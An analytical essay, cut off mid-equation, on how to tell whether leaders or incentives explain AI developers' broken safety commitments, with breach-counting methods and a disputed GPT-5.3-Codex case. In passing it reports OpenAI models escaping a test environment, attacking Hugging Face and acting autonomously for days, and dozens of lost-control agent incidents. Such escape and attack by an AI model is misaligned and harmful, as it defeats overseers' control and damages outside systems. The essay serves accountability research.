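# Separating the effects of leadership from those of incentives in AI developers' records of broken safety commitments

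## What has to be separated, and which claim is being made

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published promises about how they will test those systems and what they will do if they find something dangerous. They have kept these promises unevenly. When a company falls short, observers tend to blame either the people who run it or the pressures it works under. The explanation matters because blaming the leaders suggests replacing the chief executive, while blaming the pressures suggests changing the laws, owners or sources of money. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because there are only five or six leading developers, and most have had the same leader for as long as the promises have existed.

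### The developers and what they have promised

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most frameworks set capability thresholds. If a model passes one, for example by becoming skilled enough at helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer must add safeguards. Nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. xAI and Amazon had promised to halt releases but not development.

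A safety commitment is a developer's public promise about testing, safeguards, disclosure or pausing, made in its own policy or in a pledge to governments. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to governments that they would publish frameworks, and four more joined later. According to coverage gathered on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page, the industry signed on to President Trump's voluntary safety pact in October 2026.

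Some commitments set a numerical limit that can be checked. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI responded that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Conduct that falls short of a commitment in force at the time is a breach, and whether this release qualifies depends on how breaches are counted. Rewriting a commitment is a revision, which may weaken the commitment without breaching it.

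Most comparisons include five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some also include Microsoft and Amazon. Dario Amodei leads Anthropic (ABC News, 2026, *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?*). Sam Altman was still chief executive of OpenAI on 1 December 2026, when Moore (2026, *The rate of change has really been astonishing*) covered his appearance with Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Satya Nadella is chief executive of Microsoft, and Arshad (2026) describes his plans for its workforce in *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template*. Under Nadella, Ali Farhadi leads the Superintelligence team, which builds Microsoft's own frontier models (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft 2.5*).

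The other three need more explanation. Elon Musk folded xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX. In October 2026 he said the unit, by then called SpaceXAI, would become SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026) in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. Comparisons of safety practice generally keep the name xAI. Meta has both a chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and a chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, traces the company's AI laboratory to one phone call between them. At Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August 2026 to become the unit's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Sundar Pichai, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

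| Developer | Leaders, December 2026 | Safety framework (title in December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | Preparedness Framework |
| Google DeepMind | Sundar Pichai, chief executive of the parent; Koray Kavukcuoglu, head of the unit | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive; Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer | Frontier AI Framework |
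| xAI | Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX | Risk Management Framework |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella, chief executive; Ali Farhadi, head of the Superintelligence team | Frontier Governance Framework |
| Amazon | Matt Garman, chief executive of AWS | Frontier Model Safety Framework |

These companies clearly behave differently, and the difference needs explaining. In July 2026, a panel of seven experts for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The grades are only a rough guide to which companies keep their promises, because they cover safety practice in general, including areas where a company may have promised nothing.

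### Two explanations

One explanation is that leaders' beliefs and character decide whether a company keeps an inconvenient promise. The frameworks leave much to the judgement of whoever applies them. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it classed the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. Under its framework, that classification appeared to require safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. Gallagher reports that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and interpreted the requirement as not applying. A different leader might have chosen the stricter reading.

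Leaders describe their own role in these terms. Altman, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), maintained that safety must set the company's pace and business pressure must not. Anthropic itself began when its founders left OpenAI with their own ideas about how to develop AI, as ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) recalls. Anthropic has also turned down money. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and forfeited the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. A crude story about profit does not predict that. (A subtler one might, if staff and customers valued the refusal.)

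The rival explanation is that anyone leading the company would yield to the same incentives, which here means the pressures created by funding, competitive position, product mix, corporate form and law. Gallagher argues that commitments have weakened because of a system in which companies write their own rules and judge their own performance, "not because the people involved are negligent". She cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that investors and suppliers of computing power will not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. On their reasoning, even a company founded for safety must behave like a profit maximiser to keep its access to money and computing power.

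In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the core promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, pointed to competitors who were "blazing ahead".

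The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Four companies under four different leaders moved in the same direction, as the incentives explanation predicts. This is decent evidence, but it concerns revisions, and a leader who openly revises a promise may still refuse to break one in secret. The four moves were also not independent, since each company that loosens its pledge makes it easier for the next to do so.

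Insiders' testimony deserves less weight than it usually gets. Someone who helped write a promise has a reason to say that pressure undid it, and a chief executive has a reason to say that pressure does not move him. Both may be sincere, and both may be right, because a leader might matter a good deal when money is plentiful and hardly at all when a rival has just released something better. It is more useful to ask how much of a company's conduct would have been different under another leader.

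### The same company, the same month, another leader

A leadership effect is the difference between a company's actual conduct and what its conduct would have been under another leader, with everything else unchanged, including the month, the bank balance and the rivals. Let $Y_A(a)$ be the number of breaches at company A in a given period under its actual leader, $a$, and $Y_A(b)$ the number it would have had under $b$. The leadership effect is $Y_A(a) - Y_A(b)$.

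A leader's effect is therefore always relative to a named alternative. Altman's effect could be close to zero compared with the deputy most likely to replace him, but large compared with a cautious outsider, so people who disagree about whether "Altman matters" may only be making different comparisons. Nobody ever observes $Y_A(b)$, because Company A had only one leader that month.

So people reach for a substitute, usually another company, B, which $b$ really does lead. The gap they see then has two parts:

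$$Y_A(a) - Y_B(b) = [Y_A(a) - Y_A(b)] + [Y_A(b) - Y_B(b)]$$

The first bracket is the leadership effect at company A. The second is the gap that would remain if $b$ ran both companies, which includes the effects of every difference between them apart from the leader. In an invented example, company A has one breach in a year and company B has five, a gap of four. If $b$ would have had four breaches at A, leadership accounts for three of the gap and circumstances for one. If $b$ would have had only one breach at A, the published facts would be the same, but leadership would account for none of the gap.

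### Four things that can pass for leadership

A confounder is something that influences both who leads and how the company behaves, and so can mimic a leadership effect. Google DeepMind shows how this might happen. When Kavukcuoglu took over in August 2026, the next flagship model was months behind its June target and several senior researchers had left, Nolan reports. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the unit breaches more commitments in 2027 than it did in 2025. Observers would notice the new man and blame him. But a lag behind rivals could have helped bring about the change of leader, and the same lag could push any head of the unit to cut testing short. (Google presented the change as formalising a move that Hassabis was already making away from daily management, so the first half of that story is conjecture.)

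The confounder in that example is competitive position. The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* reports that Google had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Its *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* reports that Musk told the staff of Cursor, a coding company SpaceX had just bought, that SpaceX's AI unit had also fallen behind. Karnofsky's description of enormous pressure came from a company near the front, so companies that are behind are not the only ones under pressure that could lead them to cut corners.

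Similarly, a company that depends on outside capital will tend to choose, or keep, a leader who is good at raising it, and that dependence also makes a delayed launch expensive whoever is in charge. The developers' funding differs widely. Anthropic's losses in 2026 exceeded $80 billion, and it warned prospective shareholders of investments that "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance", as Collins (2026) reported in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*. It listed on the Nasdaq in November. OpenAI had no timeline for a listing as of September, according to Constantin (2026) in *We now have an AI research intern*. Meta can pay for AI out of its advertising business, but it is still under pressure. Its finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", Witman reports. Comparing Amodei with Zuckerberg therefore also means comparing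 two ways of paying for computing power.

Product mix is easier to overlook. A company that sells many products has more launches, and so more chances to break a promise about launches. It may also want a manager with a record of shipping products. *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (roughly, "From research lab to AI product factory, DeepMind is changing Google"), published by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 in 2026, lists what DeepMind released within a few weeks in late 2026: new Gemini models, tools for building agents, speech software and a generator of interactive worlds. If breaches increased during such a period, we would have to divide them by the number of launches before inferring much about Kavukcuoglu's scruples. Other product lines might ease the commercial pressure. SpaceX rents data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers'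 Group Chat* (2026) notes, so it can earn money from AI even when its own models lag.

Finally, corporate form determines who can appoint and dismiss the leader and whom the leader answers to. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, while Kavukcuoglu runs a division and has a boss. Nolan reports that when Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to found a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit), he said that working outside a public company left room for decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. If he is right, the same person would behave differently under the two forms. People like Dean also choose the form that suits them, so form and character are correlated.

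Law is also an incentive, but it is less likely to explain why American developers differ from one another. California's SB 53, for instance, requires all large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

Leaders can also shape the incentives. If the leader chose the funding or the product line, that choice mediates part of the leadership effect, so an analyst who controls for it will underestimate how much the leader matters.

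### Four claims that need different evidence

People who argue that "leadership matters" may be making any of four claims.

1. Leaders matter on average: replacing one with another typically changes how many commitments a company breaches.
2. A type of leader does better: putting someone who is, for example, worried about catastrophe in charge leads a company to keep more of its promises.
3. A given leader caused a given breach.
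4. Knowing who leads a company helps to predict its breaches.

Establishing the claim about averages requires evidence from many changes of leader in otherwise similar circumstances. A single scandal is not enough, however well documented, and five or six companies provide few changes to study.

A claim about types of leader needs all that and also a way of sorting leaders that does not depend on the conduct it is meant to explain. Public statements are a poor basis for sorting them. The Future of Life Institute found that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation. Leaders could also matter a great deal even if their worry about catastrophe makes no difference, because some other trait matters instead, such as stubbornness or attention to detail.

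Blaming one leader for one breach requires evidence about that particular case rather than a statistical comparison. If xAI's release of its coding model was a breach, showing that Musk caused it would require evidence that he made or shaped the decision, and some reason to think that a plausible alternative head of xAI would have held the model back. Minutes, messages and testimony could supply the first. The second is harder to show, because anyone running xAI would have faced the same competitive position and could have made the same argument about coding models. Average effects across the industry do not settle the question either way, because leaders might matter in general even if this release would have gone ahead under any of them.

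Prediction requires only that leaders' names correlate with breaches in the track record, for whatever reason, so it can succeed even when all three causal claims are false. Suppose six companies each have ten commitments in force. Three are short of money and break four commitments a year each, while the other three are comfortable and break one each. Money is the only cause, and any leader in the same post would produce the same figures. But investors in the poor companies happen to prefer leaders who seldom mention catastrophe, while the boards of the comfortable companies prefer leaders who worry about it.

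Forecasting the industry average of 2.5 breaches for every company will miss by 1.5 each time, while forecasts based on last year's figures for each leader will be four or one and always right. Yet no company's figure would change if any two of the leaders swapped jobs. The average leadership effect is zero, the worriers keep no more promises than others would in their place, and no leader caused any breach. The leader-based forecasts fail when a leader moves between the two groups of companies. A company that is short of money will still have four breaches under a worrier, although the forecast was one, and a comfortable company will still have one under a leader who seldom mentions catastrophe, although the forecast was four.

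An inspector deciding which company to visit first, or a customer deciding which one to trust this year, can use a forecast based on companies' past records without knowing why it works. A board deciding whether to replace its chief executive needs to know why, because the replacement would change the conditions the forecast relies on.

### Who counts as the leader

All four claims assume it is clear who the leader is. It could be the chief executive, a controlling founder, the head of the AI unit or the person responsible for the safety policy. At xAI, Musk is both chief executive and controlling founder. At other developers, different people hold these roles, and the answer depends on which of them is treated as the leader.

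Whether Google has changed leaders since safety frameworks began depends on who counts as its leader. If it is Pichai, there has been no change, so nothing Google has done differently over those years can be attributed to one. If it is the head of DeepMind, the leader changed in August 2026, and a before-and-after comparison becomes possible. At Meta, the choice of leader affects how an analyst classifies the company. Wang has called for the industry to rethink how it develops advanced systems, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026). If Wang counts as the leader, Meta might be grouped with companies whose leaders worry about losing control of AI. But Zuckerberg can overrule Wang, and if he counts as the leader, the classification would have to rest on his own record.

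The owner of the safety policy is sometimes the most relevant person, but can be hard to identify. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can override it, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. The institute could not establish which internal body, if any, can halt a release at Google DeepMind independently of the executives. An effect credited to the author of a policy may be due to whoever decides when to set it aside.

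A sensible rule is to ask who could have decided differently about the commitment. For a skipped test, that may be the head of the unit; for a voided pledge to pause, it is probably the chief executive or the founder. The analyst should settle this before looking at the breaches, because trying all four definitions and reporting the one that fits best makes a chance finding more likely in a sample of six.

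## Build a breach record that can be compared across companies

A breach record is a dated list of a developer's breaches, together with the commitments it could have breached. People tend to compile the breaches and forget the commitments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a dashboard of policy changes and violations at the major AI companies, and Gallagher, who writes for the group, draws her cases from it. A list of violations shows which companies the group has caught, but not which company breaches its commitments most readily, because it leaves out the commitments each company could have breached but kept.

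### List the promises first

An analyst should finish listing the promises before reading about any scandal. Each entry needs the exact wording, the date it took effect, the date it lapsed and any condition that triggers it. The analyst also needs to save copies of the documents, because companies replace them and take old versions down.

More than one document can bind a company at once. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Since May 2026 OpenAI has also had a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published to comply with California's SB 53, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). This second document commits OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories. Two of the categories,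 harmful manipulation and loss of control, have no counterpart among the older document's three areas. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a thin Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. A breach record that includes only each company's best-known policy will miss some promises and any breaches of them.

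The analyst also has to choose a unit of counting. Forlini reports that OpenAI assigned no risk tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and that the Midas Project therefore alleged at least three violations of SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. If the allegation is right, the analyst could count one breach, on the theory that OpenAI decided once to ignore the tiers, or three, one for each release, or twelve, one for each release and category. Any of these units will work if the analyst applies it to every company, and to kept promises as well as broken ones. One advantage of counting once per promise per release is that a release is when a company has to choose between the promise and the schedule.

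### Pair each allegation with the reply, and keep revisions apart

The record should include companies' replies, because they often change what a company is accused of. In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had carried out additional safety evaluations. If so, Google may have kept its promise to evaluate. The remaining complaint would be that it didn't publish the results, which is a breach only if Google had promised to publish them.

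Dates alone are enough, or nearly enough, to decide some other cases. xAI published its full framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had accepted at Seoul. Its best defence would be that it published a draft in February, but the draft was mostly placeholders.

Researchers should judge a company's conduct by the wording of the commitment in force at the time. If a company weakens a promise and then acts on the new wording, that counts as a revision rather than a breach, so Anthropic's removal of its pause promise in February 2026 goes on a separate list of revisions. If the company acts first and rewrites the promise afterwards, the action still counts as a breach. The two lists should never be added together, but readers need both, because a company could avoid any recorded breaches by revising every promise just before it became inconvenient.

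Clarifications are harder to classify. When a company says that a commitment always meant something narrower than outsiders supposed, the analyst has to decide what the original text required.

### Divide by the promises that events put to the test

Suppose that in one year company A had 40 commitments tested and broke six, while company B had five tested and broke two. (Both companies and their figures are invented.) A broke three times as many commitments as B, but B has the worse record by rate, because it broke 40% of its tested commitments and A broke 15%.

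The denominator of the breach rate should include only promises that a company had an occasion to break. A promise to halt development if a model reaches some threshold isn't tested until a model reaches it. Counting that promise as kept before then makes the breach rate look too low for companies whose promises concern remote events. If only 20 of A's 40 commitments had been tested, its breach rate would be 30%.

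Some promises do come into play, but outsiders can't see whether the company keeps them. A promise to guard against theft by the company's own staff is one example. The record should mark these outcomes as "unknown". If ten of A's 40 commitments have unknown outcomes, and the six known breaches are among the other 30, A's true breach rate could be anywhere from 15% to 40%, which makes the comparison with B unreliable.

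A company can also lower its breach rate by promising things it would have done anyway. One remedy is a second comparison limited to promises all the companies have made, such as the Seoul pledge to publish a framework. This comparison will cover few promises, but no company can improve its result by adding easy ones.

### What the existing scores measure

Three published assessments already do part of this work. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring whether companies keep their word. The researchers split the eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and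 the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Their evidence was what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%. Meta scored 66.7% and Apple came last with 13.3%. xAI had not signed. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the early signatories' business practices better. If they are right, the score partly measures incentives, because it depends on how easy the promises were for each company to keep.

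A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so it does not establish a breach. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly. Eleven companies scored zero on securing model weights, the files that make up a trained model, and some of them may have had good reasons not to disclose their security measures.

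Other rules in the study are generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. The average for watermarking was 92.2% across all 16 companies and 83.9% among the eight that had something to watermark. The researchers also gave credit for a good step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal, so a company could breach a commitment and still score on it. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

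In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, graded twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria, with scores ranging from 8% to 35%. The scores measure the quality of the written frameworks, not whether companies follow them. They are still useful for a breach record because they indicate how demanding each company's promises are, and a low breach rate is less of an achievement when the promises are easy to keep.

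The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, the source of the letter grades quoted earlier, is broader. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Not every reviewer graded every domain, and each could decide how to weigh the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the results across domains.

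One of the 37 indicators directly concerns adherence to the Seoul pledges, while others cover benchmark results, military work and the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute relies mainly on public information and acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful. Four of the nine companies, including xAI, did not return its questionnaire. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use to this edition, which may partly explain Meta's rise and xAI's fall since the last one.

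One of the index's indicators measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Another records whether the company endorsed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Both are reasonable in a general assessment of safety, but an analyst who uses the overall grade to test whether worried leaders run safer companies will find some correlation simply because the grade already includes the leaders' worry.

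### How leaders change the record without changing the conduct

Even a record confined to breaches has a related problem. The number that ends up in it is

$$R = N \times p \times d$$

where $N$ is the number of commitments put to the test, $p$ is the share that the company breaks and $d$ is the share of those breaches that outsiders detect. People who ask whether a leader keeps promises want to know about $p$. A safety-minded leader may well lower $p$, but may also promise more, which raises $N$, and publish more about what goes wrong, which raises $d$. Such a leader could collect more recorded breaches than a careless one.

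Dividing by $N$ corrects for the number of commitments a company makes, but not for the share of its breaches that outsiders detect. Suppose two companies each break eight of 40 commitments. One publishes enough for outsiders to find six of the breaches, and the other publishes so little that they find only two. The recorded breach rates are 15% and 5%, so an observer would wrongly conclude that the secretive company's leader is more scrupulous.

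Companies with stronger reputations for safety probably also receive more scrutiny. Gallagher calls Anthropic's revision the most important of her cases, partly because Anthropic had made the strongest commitment in the industry, though she says it is not the worst. It is sensible for a watchdog to focus on such cases, but the resulting list is not an even sample of companies' conduct.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests how many incidents outsiders can miss. In July 2026 OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the state sued in November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, and that it had publicly disclosed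 only 27. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be self-serving, but if it is true, other companies have unpublished incidents too, and the totals available for comparison depend on which companies investigators have questioned.

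Each of those incidents counts as a breach only if a public commitment in force at the time ruled it out, however alarming it was. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, but an internal policy is a safety commitment only if the company also made the promise in public. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, which is easier to turn into entries because the analyst can look up the public assurances.

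Openness has the opposite effect on the scores in Wang and colleagues' study, where a company gains a point by documenting what it does. The same documentation gives watchdogs something to check. Openness can therefore contribute both to OpenAI's top score in that study and to its being the subject of several of the allegations described here.

Uneven detection cannot be fully corrected, but it helps to record how each breach came to light and to make a second count of only the breaches that outsiders would have noticed however secretive the company was. This second count would include a missed publication deadline or a missing risk tier, but not a breach revealed by a subpoena or a candid technical report. It will be small and will overrepresent paperwork breaches, so it should be reported alongside the full count.

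### A contested breach: GPT-5.3-Codex

In many entries, the parties agree on what the company did but disagree on what it had promised. The best-documented example is the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its framework. Within days of the model's release in February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that this rating required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

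The disputed words are in a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For each danger level, the table lists the capability, the resulting risk and the required safeguards. The safeguards column for High cybersecurity calls for protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. But the risk column describes the danger of models slipping past OpenAI's controls as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

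OpenAI maintained that the autonomy condition applied to the safeguards as well. In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, the company called its own wording ambiguous, explained what it had meant and promised to make this more explicit in future versions. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

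OpenAI has a fair argument from purpose, because the sentence about autonomy gives the only reason in that row why a cybersecurity rating should call for protection against misalignment. The wording supports OpenAI less well. A separate table in the framework already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards where long-range autonomy coincides with High capability in any area, so the cybersecurity requirement would add very little if it also depended on autonomy.

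Outside readers mostly sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher cites two commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who reached the same conclusion. All of them read the text after the dispute had started. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written in April 2025 before anyone had a stake in this model, describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers such safeguards. This was a passing remark in a tentative first reaction, so it adds only a little to the Midas Project's case.

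Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it treated autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it. The system card also reports that the US government's testers saw the model produce novel results after tens of hours of analysis. This doesn't prove autonomy in the framework's sense, but it makes it harder to assume that the model lacked it.

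The conduct is hardly in dispute, because OpenAI wrote that its monitoring of internal use was asynchronous and so could not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report would require. If the promise applied, OpenAI very probably broke it. It probably did apply, because the public could rely only on the published text, and the more natural reading of that text contains no autonomy condition. OpenAI's note about what it had meant belongs on the list of revisions, because it appeared with the release and can't change what the text had required until then.

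The argument revived after the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models reportedly operated on their own for days. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The attack deserves its own entry because the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased system, and what they could do in July does not establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. By August OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework and had paused its largest planned training run of one kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The new version will also go on the list of revisions when it appears.

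### A coding sheet

Disputes like this one make a single total misleading, so it is better to give one total with the contested breaches and one without. If two of company A's six breaches and one of company B's two are contested, A's rate is between 10% and 15% and B's is between 20% and 40%, so A has the better record either way.

Two people should fill in the sheet separately. Wang and colleagues' two scorers disagreed on nearly a quarter of their entries despite written criteria, so one coder's entries will reflect a good deal of personal judgement. The field for who made the decision should come after the severity field, so that the coder's opinion of a chief executive is less likely to affect the severity rating.

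| Field | What to enter | Entry for GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Day of the conduct, and the version of the commitment in force | 5 February 2026; Preparedness Framework, version 2 |
| Commitment text | Exact words, with any condition that triggers them | At High cybersecurity capability, safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |
| Conduct | What the company did, and how outsiders learned of it | Used the model internally with monitoring that it acknowledged was not adequate for a safeguards report; disclosed in its own system card |
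| Reply | The company's best answer | The requirement applies only alongside long-range autonomy, which the model had not shown |
| Severity | The harm that the promise guards against, and any harm that followed | Serious potential harm; the allegation cites no actual harm |
| Who decided | The person or body that could have decided otherwise | OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice; individual unknown |
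| Confidence | Separate ratings for the conduct and for whether the commitment applied | Conduct: high. Commitment applied: moderate |

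## Compare the companies, and count what five or six of them can show

Once each company has a breach record, the next step is to check whether the companies with good records have a different kind of leader. Those companies also tend to have different products, charters and sources of money, which makes the effect of leadership hard to isolate. The table below covers the usual five developers and Microsoft.

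| Company | Leader's stated view of catastrophic risk | Main source of money | Competitive position, autumn 2026 | Products | Corporate form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei warns of it | Outside investors | At the front | AI | Public benefit corporation; a trust can appoint a growing share of the board |
| OpenAI | Altman warns of it, less starkly than he once did | Outside investors | At the front | AI | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation |
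| Google DeepMind | Hassabis warns of it; Pichai seldom does | Google's profits | Behind | Search, advertising, cloud services, AI | Division of a for-profit company |
| Meta | Zuckerberg plays it down; Wang warns of it | Advertising | Behind | Social networks, advertising, AI | For-profit company under its founder's control |
| xAI | Musk warns of it | SpaceX | Behind | Rockets, satellites, AI | Division of a for-profit company |
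| Microsoft | Nadella has played it down | Software and cloud services | Behind, with its own models | Software, cloud services, AI | For-profit company |

The column of stated views needs the most evidence. Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%, according to the Future of Life Institute, and he, Altman and Hassabis all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Altman's view has softened since 2015, when he expected AI to "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". By 2025 he thought living through the change would feel "impressive but manageable". Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014.

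The heads of diversified technology companies have mostly dismissed the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Nadella told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", meaning AI that matches people in every area. When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". In 2018 Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the fear overhyped. For years, then, what a company sold was a good guide to what its leader would say about extinction.

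The gap narrowed in September 2026. Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that this all happened within nine hours. Nadella backed outside evaluators, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026). Zuckerberg (2026) did not agree to a slowdown, and argued in a post on X that September that every lab already had the incentive to train its models safely. A month earlier, in *The Future is for Everyone*, he had found it surprising that talk among AI developers was "so filled with doom".

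### Four confounders that look like one

The other four columns can be written as yes-or-no questions: does the company depend on outside investors, is it at the front of the field, does it sell little besides AI, and does its charter set a public purpose alongside profit? The answer to all four is yes for Anthropic and OpenAI, and no for the other four companies. (Google's competitive position is the most doubtful entry, because it was about to release Gemini 4.) The four confounders therefore have the same entries and amount to a single column.

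The leader's view follows nearly the same pattern. If Pichai counts as Google's leader, the worried leaders are those of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. So only xAI can help an analyst separate the effect of a leader's worry from the effects of everything else about a company.

Until February 2026, not even xAI could help separate the effects of leadership from those of incentives, because it was a specialist AI company that depended on outside capital. When Musk said in October 2024 that there might be a 10% to 20% chance of AI going bad, xAI was reportedly negotiating a funding round that would value it at about $40 billion (Fortune, 2024). Three specialist companies had leaders who warned of catastrophe, and three diversified ones had leaders who didn't. No statistical method can separate the effects of two factors that match in every case. SpaceX then bought xAI, making it the only one of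 the six with both a leader who had warned of catastrophe and a diversified business.

### What six companies can show

Suppose an analyst tries to explain each company's breach rate with a standard regression:

$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L_i + \beta_2 F_i + \beta_3 P_i + \beta_4 M_i + \beta_5 C_i + \varepsilon_i$$

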